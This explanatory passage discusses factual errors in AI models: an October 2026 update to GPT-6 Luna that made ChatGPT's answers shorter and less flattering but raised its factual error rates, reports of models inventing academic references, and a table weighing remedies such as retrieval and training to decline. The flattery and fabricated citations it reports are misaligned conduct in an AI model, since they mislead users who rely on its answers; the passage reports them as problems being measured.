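An updated assistant can make more factual errors than the version it replaces. OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, on 29 October 2026 to make its answers shorter and less flattering. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), OpenAI's safety report shows that the updated model made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures, though fewer than the August model. OpenAI gives the error rates only in a chart. On OpenAI's health questions, answers became about 12% shorter and the score, adjusted for length, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out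 of 100. So shorter answers don't always contain fewer errors, although they did in the biography experiments.

Models now invent references less often when users ask them directly. An analysis described by UA.News, published in a blog post without peer review, found that new models rarely or never attribute claims to non-existent academic sources. Topaz, whose group had counted fabricated references in biomedical papers, suggested that continued use of older models may partly explain the rise in such references in published papers.

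### Which remedy suits which cause?

| Measure | False output it can reduce | What it can leave or add |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training a steady assistant | Popular misconceptions, fiction stated as fact | A default culture, claims true only of humans |
| Naming a place, period or community | Claims true elsewhere, blends of two conventions | Stereotypes, facts the model never learned |
| Retrieving documents | Rare facts, outdated facts | Conflicts between documents, copied errors |
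| Training to decline | Rare facts, details that the genre demands | Confident misconceptions, lost right answers |

The evidence is uneven. Retrieval and declining to answer are designed to reduce fabrication, but no experiment described here isolates how much a steadier persona reduces factual error. None of the four measures directly addresses mistakes in using facts the model already has, such as naming Einstein when the question rules him out, or counting an extra day of arrivals.
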